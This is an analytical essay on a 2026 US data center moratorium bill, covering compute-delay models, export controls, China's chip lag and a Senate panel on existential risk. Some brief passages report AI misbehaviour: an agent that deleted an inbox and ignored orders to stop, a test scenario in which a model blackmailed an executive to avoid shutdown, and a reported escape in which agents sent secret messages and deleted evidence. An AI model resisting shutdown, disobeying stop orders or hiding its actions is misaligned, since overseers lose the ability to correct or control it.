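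If compute growth stopped altogether, progress in this model would continue at first, since the labs would still have a huge number of chips to experiment with, but the gains would shrink month by month. When building resumed, the labs would be behind where they would otherwise have been on methods as well as hardware. If compute then grew at its old rate from where it had stopped, a one-year freeze would eventually delay progress by a full year.

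Much therefore depends on whether compute is the bottleneck in research, as Whitfill and colleagues assume. They tested a different part of their model by comparing larger and smaller versions of two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Time horizon rose with training compute roughly as they predicted. They don't call this decisive, and it can't show that better methods depend on experimental compute, because all the versions within a family share the same methods.

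The equation leaves out research labor, whether human or AI, and at the end of 2026 this looks like the assumption's weakest point. In *Updates from METR report*, the forecaster Tom Davidson (2026) estimates the speed-up from additional research labor, much of it AI, at about twofold so far, and sees no sign yet that a shortage of compute has held it back. He thinks this rules out the strongest versions of the bottleneck view, though compute could still become the limit later. If AI systems can get more out of each experiment, the LessWrong author's picture of labs doing better research with existing compute is more realistic now than when they wrote it.

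Scale complicates this, because some methods help very little in small models and a lot in large ones. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) gives a made-up example of a technique that makes a small training run 1.1 times as efficient and one 100,000 times larger 4 times as efficient. A lab that couldn't scale up its training runs would never get the larger gain. Davidson suspects that this effect is small in the figures companies actually use, because they probably remeasure their progress every few months. But a long freeze would leave a growing number of methods that nobody could test at the scale where they help most.

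### Half-built sites

The bill would stop work on data centers already under construction as well as new projects, so the growth of compute in the United States would fall off almost at once. The sponsors' summary could lead people to think it covers only new projects. Gigawatt-scale data centers take about two years to build, according to Epoch AI, so under that narrower freeze, sites already under construction would keep opening for about that long. A one-year freeze would then cause a gap in supply well after it had ended.

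Meta's Louisiana data center shows how much this matters. Epoch AI expects the site, called Hyperion, to have the capacity of 3.7 million H100s by January 2028. (The H100 is an Nvidia chip that the industry uses as a unit of measurement.) The largest known AI data center today, in Memphis, has the capacity of 1.5 million.

But when the freeze ended, the owner of a nearly finished data center might need only weeks to open it, and all the owners in that position would open theirs at about the same time. The formula, however, assumes that compute would return to its usual growth rate. If companies quickly made up half of the growth they had missed, half of the delay would disappear.

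### Overhang, and OpenAI's two slow years

That rush is one form of overhang. Labs could also come out of a freeze with research they hadn't been able to use at full scale, and with power plants and stored chips ready for new data centers. For someone worried about existential risk, the sudden jump in capability may be worse than losing the delay, because people would have less time to study each new level before the next one arrived.

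OpenAI may have been through something like this without any law. In November 2026 its chief scientist published *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), which records how well the company's models predict unseen text at the end of pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training. Lower perplexity means better predictions. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) analyzes the record for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Between 2022 and early 2026, the logarithm of perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year. Since February 2026 it has fallen by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast.

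It's much more likely that the earlier period was unusually slow than that algorithmic progress is now seven times as fast. If progress were that fast, a freeze would do little to slow AI. But at the rates used above, effective compute grows by a factor of about 17 in a normal year. If perplexity simply tracked the logarithm of effective compute, seven times the normal pace would multiply effective compute by several hundred million a year, which is absurd.

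A LessWrong user, gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, has an explanation along these lines. OpenAI had failed for two years to scale up its pretraining. Then it fixed the problem, applied two years' worth of ordinary research all at once, and made use of an overhang of compute in several larger training runs. gw doesn't claim to know that this is what happened, only that other explanations should have to beat it. (The philosopher Toby Ord has a duller worry, which is that the shape of the curve is an artifact of the measurement. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, doubts this but grants that it's possible.)

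If gw is right, a lab can make little progress in one area for years and then largely catch up within months. OpenAI's models also kept improving during the stall. Mowshowitz points out that pretraining differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, and that nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that time came from later stages of training and from models that reason before they answer. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, whose pretraining results were about the same. GPT-4o scored 127 on a measure of capability and o3 scored 149, and much of the gain came from reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good results.

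Anthropic's chief science officer shares the LessWrong author's concern that labs would keep making progress in other ways if pretraining were limited. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) welcomes Pachocki's proposal that labs agree not to pass certain levels of perplexity until they can monitor their models well enough, but warns that such a limit has drawbacks. As Lorica summarizes them, labs would have a reason to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has alignment problems of its own, and could use the waiting time to develop better ways to train.

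The comparison with a construction freeze is imperfect because OpenAI could get more chips throughout its slow years, and it used many of them for reinforcement learning and for serving reasoning models. Under the bill, it couldn't have added any in the United States. A construction freeze limits every use of compute, so it is harder to get around than a limit on pretraining, and the backlog when it ended would consist more of ideas and half-built sites than of idle chips.

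One commenter on the LessWrong post also worried about overhang, and said a pause helps only if people use it for safety work, which the commenter wasn't sure would happen. They suspected that the world might have to reduce its compute below today's level, because most of the algorithms for dangerous AI already exist. On that view, a freeze now is too late. But they also depended on coding agents at work and would hate to lose them, and they admitted they didn't know what an effective policy would be.

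The same person raised a problem that the delay formula leaves out. A pause at the frontier gives the developers behind it time to catch up, and some of them release models that anyone can download and use for cyberattacks or bioweapons. The very high estimates of catch-up progress are misleading about the frontier, but they are the relevant ones for this risk. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* describes an extreme version, in which novices can afford to train a model capable of helping with bioweapons soon after the first frontier lab has built one. A construction freeze would do little to prevent this, since a small enough training run doesn't need a new data center.

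### Would the bill turn people against AI safety?

The political half of the LessWrong argument is harder to test. The author credited Sanders with discussing the right things in his video, including existential risk, but thought this wouldn't help. Opposition to data centers already had a meaning, they argued, and a ban on buildings fits it much better than, say, a tax on compute would. They compared the danger to the 2024 reaction against progressives in the technology industry, which gave people like David Sacks, the investor who became Donald Trump's AI adviser, a large say in AI policy.

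In a February statement from his office, Senator Bernie Sanders said people had at first seen the moratorium as "a radical, fringe and Luddite idea", and he put the environmental complaints first. Readers of Asterisk, a magazine that ran its own criticism of the moratorium, argued about whether the statement or the bill better showed his priorities. One pointed out that the bill's findings open with warnings about jobs and existential risk. The critic correctly noted that Sanders's public statement had led with electricity, the environment and jobs, and called that choice revealing.

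The early attacks on the bill only partly fit the prediction. In *The Sanders-AOC Data Center Moratorium Doesn’t Add Up*, written for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, Hodan Omaar accused the sponsors of starting with a moratorium and then casting "a net of disparate fears" wide enough to build support for it. She listed existential risk first among those fears, alongside household costs and jobs, and used the safety argument as her clearest example of bad reasoning. This was the kind of guilt by association the LessWrong author feared. But she treated AI safety as one of the sponsors' main arguments rather than dismissing it as environmentalism.

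Reason's *AI Relies on Data Centers* (2026) called the bill "heavy-handed" and Sanders's original proposal a "social media rant". But Reason is a libertarian magazine and would presumably have disliked a treaty that monitors every large data center in the world at least as much. A general weakness in the backlash argument is that many of the bill's critics would have opposed any strong limit on AI. The bill did damage only if some people who would have supported a better law now won't, and neither of these attacks is evidence of that. The Republican governor of Texas later ordered his own data center pause, which at least suggests that the idea was still viable on the right.

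An extreme proposal can also make a moderate one look better. A company that fears a construction freeze, for example, has a reason to accept outside audits. Brad Carson's remark about Sanders as plan B seems, in context, to have been a warning along these lines more than a statement of his own second choice. He told The Philadelphia Inquirer that the White House was taking a risk by betting so heavily on very limited regulation, with Sanders's bill as the alternative if that bet failed.

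Some evidence suggests that public anger about data centers gets results. The Inquirer reported that the White House had acknowledged the public's skepticism, and that in March officials brought technology leaders to Washington to commit to paying for the electricity they use. But the companies offered only money for electricity. AI safety advocates who join this coalition may find that it wins, and that the companies buy off its larger members first.

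### The author's best case, and 2028

The LessWrong author did see ways for things to go well. In their favorite, the bill would make a pause on AI something politicians could discuss seriously, and then fail. Policymakers in Washington would recognize the risks without a badly aimed law or a long fight over it.

This hope is coherent but awkward to campaign for, because supporters can't easily ask a senator to introduce a bill and ask everyone else to vote it down. The lesson people take from a bill also depends on what they think it is about. If they remember this one as a fight over electricity, the idea that spreads will be a pause on data center construction rather than on AI.

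The author also acknowledged that a moratorium might pass and do some good. If it lasted six to twelve months, it might delay the most important decisions about AI until after the 2028 election, leaving them to a president the author expected to handle them better. They named Gavin Newsom, JD Vance and Marco Rubio as the leading candidates in prediction markets, and preferred that group to the current administration.

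The model can also be used to test this scenario. A one-year freeze that delayed AI by five to seven months would push a system past the inauguration in January 2029 only if a lab would otherwise have finished it in about the summer of 2028 or later. Anything due earlier would still arrive under the current president. A freeze from mid-2026 until the inauguration would have delayed AI by about 13 to 17 months, enough to push back systems due from about the end of 2027 until after the inauguration. So the scenario requires a freeze that lasts for most of a presidential term, which the author thought politically impossible.

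A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum, where people discuss how to do the most good and often focus on AI risk, thought Ocasio-Cortez was very likely to run for president in 2028. The commenter noted that she had been careful about which policies she endorsed, and thought she was either testing how voters would respond to AI regulation or had already decided to run on it. If she ran, the commenter added, she could press other Democratic candidates, including Newsom, whose state is home to most of the leading AI companies, to take up similar measures.

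This is probably the best argument that a doomed bill was worth introducing. A presidential primary can change what a whole party supports, whether the freeze would have delayed the labs by four months or ten. Such a contest also comes close to what the LessWrong author feared, since Republicans may feel obliged to oppose a policy that Democrats compete over in a primary. The effect also depends heavily on which version Ocasio-Cortez would run on. Rivals who copied her office's June announcement would be promising to stop construction for reasons that have little to do with AI escaping human control.

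## The Asterisk objection: export controls and the conditions for lifting the moratorium

The bill addresses AI development abroad by banning the export of AI hardware. Nat Purser, who works on AI policy at the advocacy group Public Knowledge, thought the ban caused problems of its own. She apparently wrote most of Asterisk's *Pausing isn't policy* before the bill came out, then updated the piece.

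### Good politics, bad policy

Purser believes Sanders is sincere. In 1982, as mayor of Burlington, he wrote to Ronald Reagan that nuclear weapons could destroy all life on the planet, and she thinks he is now giving a similar warning about AI. She sees why he picked data centers, which are visible and already attract anger over electric bills, pollution and AI itself. But she calls the moratorium a "double-bank shot" because it would regulate buildings to restrict compute, and restrict compute to slow the growth of capabilities.

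Purser's main practical objection is that companies would build elsewhere. She argues that controls on nuclear weapons have worked fairly well because weapons programs need rare materials, while data centers need land, electricity, cooling, fiber and chips, most of which are available in many countries. Singapore paused new data centers between 2019 and 2022, but building continued in the region, and Microsoft, Google and Amazon have committed billions of dollars to Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia. Purser expects the same to happen after an American freeze. Forecasters already expect data center capacity in the Middle East to grow from 1 to 3.3 gigawatts in five years.

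Chips are the exception on her list. Companies that couldn't build in Singapore could install Nvidia's chips in Malaysia, but this bill would forbid installing them there. Singapore is therefore a much less useful comparison for this bill than for a freeze without an export ban. The Middle East is also a small destination so far. Even 3.3 gigawatts is only about 15% of the average power that American data centers drew in 2024.

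Purser also objects that the bill's definition of an AI data center covers ordinary cloud facilities, and points out that AI made up about a quarter of data center workloads in 2025. But a company could easily dodge a narrower definition by building a liquid-cooled data center for "general cloud services" and filling it with AI work once it was finished.

Instead of a freeze, she wants Congress to fund an AI safety institute that could require evaluations of frontier models. She would also protect whistleblowers, expand unemployment insurance, and impose aggressive chip export controls without the bill's other conditions. She doesn't explain what should happen if a model fails its evaluation. The bill is stricter on that point, because the government would have to approve AI products before their release and could refuse.

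### The reply in the comments

One commenter wrote that the essay didn't make sense now that the bill had an export ban. With the ban, they argued, the bill was "the closest thing to a pause anyone in office is offering". They said they had frantically updated their own book on the topic the week before. The commenter may have been Garrison Lovely, who announced a book on how to stop the AI industry from replacing people in *"Sam Altman Would Hate It"*, but this is only a guess.

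The commenter also thought Purser should have judged Sanders's priorities by the bill's findings rather than by his February statement. They rejected her warning that export controls can speed up other countries' efforts to make their own chips. They wrote that China was already trying as hard as it could and that experts thought it was still years from catching up.

Purser stood by her choice of the statement, replying that the bill's requirements emphasize labor and resource use just as heavily. She agreed that the bill was the closest thing to a pause available and would "at least marginally" slow AI development if it were politically possible. But she didn't see why the US should use its shrinking lead in chips to push American labor and environmental priorities on other countries, when it could use export controls separately as tools for AI safety.

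The commenter replied by quoting the export conditions, which list "AI safety concerns and existential risks" before workers and the environment. But that wording comes from the sponsors' summary, *Section by Section*, not from the bill. The bill text published by the U.S. Senate requires foreign laws to be comparable to those that would end the American freeze, and doesn't rank them. The commenter was right that the export ban makes the bill more like a pause, but the ban is less about existential risk than they thought.

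### Which countries could still buy American chips

On the day the bill became law, the United States itself would not have the laws the bill required of its customers, and the Center for AI Safety noted that no other country would either. A country would need, among other things, government approval of AI products before release, policies to share AI companies' wealth with the public, and a local veto over new data centers. The European Union regulates AI more heavily than the US does, but its governments don't approve every AI product in advance. China requires many chatbot developers to register with regulators before offering their products to the public, so it might come closer to meeting the approval condition than most American allies, though it would presumably fail several others.

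The bill has no test for "comparable", though the ban's strictness depends on that word. It also doesn't specify who could challenge the commerce secretary's judgment. A secretary who disliked the ban could greatly weaken it by deciding that a friendly country's laws were close enough.

The export clause also doesn't require other countries to freeze construction. They would have to match the safeguards that Congress must enact to end the American freeze. If Norway passed all of those laws before Congress did, developers there could buy as many American chips as they liked and build under the new rules while construction in the US remained frozen. A small country that could legislate quickly would have a strong reason to do this, since it might become the only place in the world where anyone could legally build a large new data center with American AI chips.

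### A Gulf campus, a European cloud and a Chinese lab

At first, the ban would let builders finish the walls and cooling of OpenAI's planned data center in the United Arab Emirates, but not bring in new American chips. It would also stop the owner from buying chips from another company in the Emirates, because it covers transfers within a country. Chips already running at the site could stay in use.

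The obvious substitute is Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips. The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China's best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026) reports that the company is exploring markets such as Malaysia and Egypt. But Huawei's rotating chairman, Eric Xu, said in late November that it could not make enough chips even for China, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *华为中国份额反超英伟达* (2026). A few other countries with strong demand would get small quantities, but most buyers in the Gulf would have to wait for now.

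However, the ban covers hardware but not its remote use, so the bill wouldn't stop anyone from renting time on American chips already installed abroad. The bill also doesn't cover model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Lawfare, a publication on national security law, notes that the Biden administration briefly put weights under export control before Trump rescinded the rule. So an American lab could send its model to data centers abroad, serve its customers from there, and use the chips this frees at home to train its next model.

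A European cloud company would be in a worse position than an American one because the export ban has no exception for repairs. Suppose the European company owns a liquid-cooled, 30-megawatt data center near Stockholm. An American owner of the same building could still replace a failed processor. Even if the Swedish site ran only payroll software, it would meet the bill's hardware test, so its owner could not import a replacement processor or even a network switch. The site's capacity would shrink a little every year, while the American building's would stay the same.

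The US would be doing this to countries whose help it needs. The Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and keeping them out of China depends on the Dutch government's cooperation. South Korea makes most high-bandwidth memory, a fast kind of memory that Epoch AI identifies as the near-term limit on Huawei's production. If Nvidia could hardly sell AI chips at home or abroad, Korean memory makers would lose a great deal of business and have a much stronger reason to sell to China. Purser doesn't go this far, but this argument may be the best one for her side.

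The export clause would not directly affect a Chinese lab that uses Huawei's chips. It could matter more to a lab with smuggled Nvidia chips. Smugglers can buy chips in a country that is allowed to have them and ship them on, but the bill would leave almost no such countries, so more of the chips would have to be smuggled out of the US. But a nearly worldwide ban would also create many more customers for smugglers, and the bill gives the Commerce Department no extra money or inspectors to catch smugglers.

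### Would a freeze give China the lead?

The Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders can’t and won’t stop AI development, and that’s good* predicts that a moratorium "would ensure that someone else wins". LessWrong's *Sanders's data center moratorium is risky strategy for AI* similarly argues that if somebody is going to build powerful AI, it would be better for it to come from labs with alignment researchers in a country with a free press.

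Not every AI safety advocate thinks it matters who wins the AI race. *Contra Leicht on AI pauses*, a LessWrong post defending pauses, argues that nobody will win in any relevant sense, because the race probably ends in extinction. That answers the objection that a pause could make America lose. But if a superintelligence built in Shanghai would kill everybody just as surely as one built in San Francisco, an American freeze helps only if it also slows development in China, or if people use the delay to make AI safer.

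American AI hardware is far ahead of China's. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, estimate that Huawei will make about 1.5 million AI chips this year and Nvidia roughly 6 million. Huawei's best chip has only a seventh of the computing power of Nvidia's B300, so the combined computing power of Huawei's chips is about 1/25 of Nvidia's. Huawei's best chip has about half the power of an H100, so all the chips it makes in 2026 would provide about half the capacity of the Memphis data center.

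The two analysts expect Huawei to stay around four years behind until 2030, in both chip performance and total compute produced. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* has an even worse forecast for Huawei, in which the best American chips go from five times as powerful as Huawei's to seventeen times by 2027. But that forecast was made before Huawei announced a faster schedule.

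A four-year lag gives a rough idea of how long a freeze could last before China overtook the US in hardware. If a freeze had begun in 2026, Huawei would need until about 2030 to make as much compute in a year as Nvidia makes now, and American labs would still have the hardware they had already installed. This estimate leaves out China's other chipmakers and assumes that the US and its allies keep restricting China's access to chipmaking machines. With those caveats, the American lead in compute would mostly survive a one-year freeze but might not survive a five-year one.

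The lead in models is much shorter, with the best Chinese models only months behind the best American ones. A year's freeze would delay American labs by roughly four to seven months, which could erase most or all of that lead. It's less clear that Chinese labs would then move ahead. Despite having far fewer chips, they keep up partly by learning from stronger models, and they would have less to learn from if American labs slowed down. A one-year freeze seems more likely to lead to a tie than to a Chinese victory. A tie isn't especially safe either, since two governments that each think they might lose have little reason to be careful.

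### Spending the lead

The commenter was probably right that a stricter ban wouldn't make China try harder. Xu called China's drive for its own chips irreversible, and said Chinese people would never accept others deciding whether they could get key products.

But that answers only part of Purser's objection, because the ban would cover nearly every country in the world. Governments in Europe, the Gulf and Southeast Asia can still buy Nvidia's chips today, so most of them have no pressing reason to pay for an alternative. The ban would give them one. They could fund their own chip industries or help pay for Huawei's new factories in return for a share of the output. Anton Leicht, who writes on international AI policy, makes a related objection in *Press Play To Continue*, an essay against pauses. He thinks the export ban does nothing about supply chains that move over time, or about owners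 who gather existing compute elsewhere. The ban would slow both, since it covers resales as well as new exports, but it would become less effective each year.

Purser wants to use American control over chips to win international cooperation on AI safety, which requires negotiators to have something to offer. For instance, the president might offer China chips in exchange for inspections and a limit on large training runs. He couldn't do this under the bill, because it has no waiver and a treaty on training runs would not satisfy its rules on utility bills or union jobs. He would have to ask Congress to change the law first.

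The government can already restrict chip exports without this bill. According to Lawfare, the Commerce Department can send a company a letter that imposes a license requirement immediately, and it has used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. A president could therefore use chips as leverage now and lift the restrictions in return for an agreement.

Leicht doubts that any of this would be enough for a treaty. If a single country refuses to join a pause, he argues, it becomes the obvious place to build, and the US is too unpopular to bring everyone in quickly. This is a serious problem for both Purser's plan and Sanders's. The export ban makes Sanders's bill a poor bargaining tool, but it also makes the bill harder to evade, at least for a few years, because a country that wanted to be a haven for AI companies would have trouble finding chips.

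### One condition about survival, and seven others

Only one of the bill's eight conditions for ending the freeze, the federal review of AI products, mentions anything like existential risk. Two of the others are about workers and wealth, and five are about data centers. A company could train an uncontrollable AI in a data center that met all five by being solar-powered, union-built and unsubsidized.

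The condition on job displacement could matter more for existential risk than Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez probably intended. Superintelligence, by definition, would do nearly every job better than a person, so a law that prevented AI from displacing workers would have to keep it off the market. But the bill requires only "policies" to prevent displacement, and Congress might decide that a retraining program was enough.

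On paper, requiring all eight conditions makes the freeze much longer. If each had an independent 80% chance of passing in a given Congress, all eight would pass together only about 17% of the time. But the chances aren't independent, and a majority could repeal the moratorium without passing any of the conditions, so the freeze's length depends mostly on who has the votes.

AI safety advocates have the most to lose once bargaining over the conditions begins. Like Shakeel Hashim in Transformer, Leicht expects them to be among the weakest members of any coalition for a pause. "You'll get a pause, but perhaps not the export ban," he writes. They would also be weak in negotiations over ending the freeze. Technology companies would presumably offer to pay for their own electricity and use union labor to avoid a federal veto over their products. A moderate senator could then vote to lift the freeze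 and tell voters that their electricity bills were protected.

*Contra Leicht on AI pauses* replies that some AI safety advocates would be happy with the slowdown alone, and that a movement against AI is coming anyway, so advocates should join it and try to steer it. Leicht answered that he also expects the movement, but doubts that advocates could steer it precisely enough to get demanding provisions like an international agreement. He worries less about them spoiling the movement than about them damaging their own cause by attaching it to a movement they can't control. The bill is some evidence for his view, since AI safety advocates got their warnings into the findings but only one phrase into the conditions for ending the freeze.

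It's less obvious that bundling in labor and environmental conditions makes the bill harder to pass. Leicht reports that moderate Democrats such as Mark Warner and John Fetterman called the idea "idiocy" and "China First" within hours of its introduction. The "China First" attack applies to any freeze on American construction, so a bill without those conditions would have drawn it too. The conditions also bring in unions and environmental groups, which have far more members than PauseAI.

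Another of Purser's readers defended the bill as a way to introduce people who worry about jobs or the environment to the wider risks of AI. They compared it to the movement for more housing, in which free-market economists, developers and socialists work together although some of them detest one another. The comparison is good, but it doesn't support the bundle of conditions. Those groups can all vote for the same housing law for different reasons, and the law doesn't have to satisfy every reason before anyone can build. Supporters of a data center freeze could also work together, but once the freeze had begun they would have to agree on when to end it. The reader hoped that the next version of the bill would include more of Purser's ideas, but the House version in June kept the same eight conditions.

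## The April panel on existential risk and the objections from the left

Neither version of the bill provides for negotiations with other governments, a gap that Hashim had pointed out. Five weeks after introducing the Senate bill, Sanders invited four researchers, two of them in China, to discuss whether AI could wipe out humanity and what countries could do about it together. The event delighted AI safety advocates but dismayed some on the left who did not object to his moratorium.

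### Seventy-five minutes at the Capitol

The panel, "The Existential Threat of AI and the Need for International Cooperation," took place on the evening of April 29, 2026, and lasted about 75 minutes, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists to Warn of Threat* (2026). Responsible Statecraft's *Sanders urges cooperation with China to avert AI apocalypse* reported that most of the audience were congressional staff and progressive activists.

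Max Tegmark, the MIT physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, had organized the 2023 pause letter. David Krueger, who had spoken at the San Francisco march in March, had initiated a one-sentence 2023 statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed that statement. Zeng Yi, who runs the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, and Xue Lan, a Tsinghua University professor who chairs China's national expert committee on AI governance, joined by video.

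Sanders opened with his usual list of jobs, lonely teenagers, privacy and elections, according to the transcript in Pekingnology's *Bernie Sanders invited two Chinese AI researchers to talk safety cooperation*. He then said it could be even more frightening if AI became smarter than people and humanity lost control of it, and that the richest people in the world were building "a runaway train with no brakes". The risk of extinction was the subject of the evening, although Hinton's warning about it comes ninth in a list of ten in the bill's findings.

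Krueger explained how people might lose control of AI. The companies are trying to build agents, AI systems that can act on their own for long periods, and the main plan for controlling them is to give them the right goals. Nobody knows how to do that reliably, or how to check afterward whether it worked. An agent with a slightly wrong goal would have a reason to resist being switched off, because it could no longer pursue that goal. As a small example, Krueger described what happened when a researcher at Meta asked an AI to tidy an inbox. It started deleting all the emails and kept going despite repeated orders to stop.

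Tegmark said he had given up his research on how AI models work inside because developers were much closer to building something uncontrollable than anyone was to understanding it. He put the risk that unregulated AI would end civilization well above Hinton's estimate of 10 to 20 percent. Krueger put it above 50 percent if nobody acted, and said that Hinton privately leans toward 50 percent but gives a lower figure out of respect for other experts.

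Zeng agreed about the danger but was more hopeful about superintelligence. His institute had sorted threats from AI into 94 classes and found a human precedent for every one, so he called AI a mirror. He thought people might teach it to be altruistic by treating other species better. He also argued from the work of Gödel and Turing that nobody can prove an AI completely safe. This overstates their results, which rule out a general method for settling every such question but still allow engineers to prove specific properties of specific programs.

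### Cooperation with China, without the bill

Xue thought international efforts so far were fragmented and not very effective. He blamed uncertainty about the risks, technology that changes faster than rules can, and the rivalry between the US and China. He wanted the two countries to find "safe zones" where they could cooperate anyway. The version of his answers in the Institute for AI International Governance's *Strengthening AI Governance and International Cooperation to Address Global Challenges* (2026) lists joint safety standards, safety technologies and protocols for emergencies.

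Tegmark argued that none of this requires trust. Reagan and Gorbachev didn't trust each other, but each knew the other didn't want to commit suicide. If the US and Chinese governments both saw that whoever built a superintelligence first would lose control of it first, each would have a selfish reason not to build one and to stop everyone else from doing so. The argument is weaker for AI because both sides in the Cold War knew what a nuclear attack would bring, whereas a government that thought it had a 90% chance of controlling a superintelligence might decide to race. Krueger answered that governments first need to learn how worried the experts are, and he doubted that the US had ever simply gone to China and proposed stopping.

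The panel made a start on the international half of a pause, but nobody on it set out what a treaty should ban or how inspectors would verify compliance. Zeng mentioned that he, Xue and Tegmark had all backed the superintelligence statement, so two well-placed Chinese advisers had publicly supported a prohibition. But neither could commit Beijing to one, and Xue described China's policy as a balance between innovation and safety, with heavy penalties only for clear dangers to the public.

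Nobody at the panel mentioned the moratorium bill. The word "moratorium" came up only when Sanders quoted the 2023 letter. He brought up data centers only to give a figure for the industry's spending and, at the end, to cite opposition to them as a sign that people want a say in AI. The bill would have been awkward to discuss there, because its export ban would cut nearly every country off from American AI chips, and Xue had said it would be frightening if a few countries had powerful AI and the rest had nothing.

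Critics in Washington objected more to the guests than to the science. Before the event, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent attacked Sanders for letting foreigners tell the US how to regulate AI, and a Washington Post editorial afterward called cooperation a dangerous fantasy. Axios' *Sanders splits with Washington on AI arms race with China* (2026) noted that Sanders was rejecting the view, dominant in both parties, that AI is a race. Even so, the White House was considering putting AI on the agenda for Donald Trump's upcoming summit with Xi Jinping, a move Sanders called a good start.

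### Krueger's account

Krueger sounded slightly dazed in a LessWrong post he wrote about the evening soon after leaving the stage. He had always thought that some politicians have real principles and deserve respect whatever their views, and hearing Sanders speak loudly and clearly about human extinction confirmed this for him more than anything else had. He had not expected Sanders to become the most outspoken advocate on the issue.

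The rest of the post helps explain why it moved him so much. Krueger had spent years trying to persuade Yoshua Bengio that AI could be an existential risk, and had nearly given up when Bengio came around. Krueger later asked what would have convinced him sooner, and Bengio said that talking to him more would have helped. Krueger had wanted to offer the same lesson from history on the panel, "keep talking", and he thought it applied to China too. He had not given up on Trump, who he thought could still stop the AI companies if he chose to.

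Krueger's post doesn't mention the moratorium. He was responding to what Sanders said about extinction, as was Shapira, who had welcomed Sanders aboard the Doom Train a few days earlier. Krueger also hoped Sanders would get through to people on the left who think AI is all hype.

### "It's made up"

Some of those people recorded their answer five days after the panel. Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, and Alex Hanna, research director of the Distributed AI Research Institute, host a podcast that mocks claims about AI. In *Bernie Goes Down the X-Risk Rabbithole* (Bender and Hanna, 2026), they and their guest Nathalie Maréchal, a technology policy researcher at Northeastern University, played clips of the panel and criticized it.

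Their basic objection is that Sanders is planning for something imaginary. Maréchal said that nuclear weapons exist and governments have tested them, whereas superintelligence doesn't exist. Bender expects it never will. Hanna argued that the evidence of rapid progress comes from poor tests, often written by the AI companies, and that high scores on them may be weak evidence of how well a system does real work. When Tegmark described an AI that had blackmailed an executive to avoid being shut down, Bender replied that researchers at Anthropic had been writing interactive fiction with a chatbot, and that the chatbot had produced a plausible next chapter.

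These are fair complaints about some of the evidence. Tegmark left out that the company and the executive were invented. But it matters less that the scenario was fictional once software can act on what a model writes. Bender herself described agents as text generators that people hook up to other software. A threatening email from such a system reaches its recipient whether or not the system understands blackmail.

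The claim that loss of control is made up also looks much weaker after the escape that OpenAI revealed in July. More than 1,000 agents took part, exchanging tens of thousands of secret messages and deleting evidence, according to Sanders (2026), in *Pause AI Development NOW*. That is still a long way from superintelligence. But safety advocates don't say that superintelligence exists, only that a government that waits for somebody to build and test one will have waited too long. In 1939, when Einstein warned Franklin Roosevelt about atomic bombs, nobody had built one of those either. (His letter helped persuade the US to build it, so safety advocates may not want to lean on the example too hard.)

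Maréchal's better argument was that the panelists had attributed decisions to AI itself rather than to those who build it, sell it and profit from it. By contrast, in debates over nuclear weapons, everybody understands that people decide how many to build and when to use them. Hanna would rather have heard who was connecting AI systems to critical services, and on whose authority. Krueger had described superintelligence in terms close to an alien invasion. If people come to see harm from AI that way, a company that causes the harm can more easily avoid blame.

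Safety advocates can answer that they blame the same people. Krueger said that autonomous AI was the companies' goal, and the marchers in San Francisco had addressed their demand to three named chief executives. A company that releases an AI it can't control is responsible for what the AI does, but the AI is still dangerous.

The two views lead to different policies, though. If the only problem is that the wrong people control AI, handing it to better people would help. In *AI Is the New AIPAC*, written for The Nation, Andrabi (2026), the spokesman of the progressive group Justice Democrats, calls for the government to eventually nationalize the industry. But if nobody knows how to control a superintelligence, a well-meaning public agency would lose control of it too.

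Bender and Hanna also worry that existential risk draws attention away from other harms. Hanna said that SB 1047, a California safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, had pushed aside work on discrimination, labor protections and copyright. Maréchal's colleagues in progressive nonprofits tell her that the same laws would help with both these harms and extinction risk, but she thinks this is impossible because extinction risk isn't real. That doesn't follow, since a rule requiring companies to test their products for discrimination would protect people whether or not extinction was a danger. Hanna's point is harder to answer, because a legislature can pass only so many laws. In the Sanders bill, however, safety advocates were the ones crowded out, as only one of the eight conditions for ending the freeze addresses their concerns.

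The hosts correctly pointed out that Sanders overstated his case when he told the audience that the Senate had held no serious discussion of the existential threat. One of the nine AI forums Chuck Schumer had organized there was entirely about it. The hosts thought the threat was getting too much attention, while Sanders wanted it to get more. In September he arranged a bipartisan briefing for senators, according to Curi (2026) in *Scoop*.

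### Industry narratives and the labor left

Paris Marx, who wrote a book on the politics of data centers, makes a more sympathetic version of the case in The Nation. Marx (2026), in *Bernie and AOC Are Taking On AI*, calls a moratorium on data center construction essential, but thinks Sanders supports it for some of the wrong reasons. Marx argues that AI companies want investors and customers to believe their products will transform everything. In Marx's view, a senator who warns that AI could replace tens of millions of workers, or turn on humanity, repeats the companies' sales pitch. Meanwhile, people suffer from high power bills, fake sexual images and chatbots that encourage self-harm.

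Marx's strongest evidence is a nine-minute video from March in which Sanders interviews Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, about privacy, democracy and his moratorium. Claude mostly agrees with the views his questions suggest. It is reasonable to criticize Sanders for this, since a chatbot's agreement is not evidence for a policy. Ocasio-Cortez comes off better because she has warned about AI psychosis and a financial bubble, worked with victims of deepfakes and, in Marx's view, listened to people who understand the technology.

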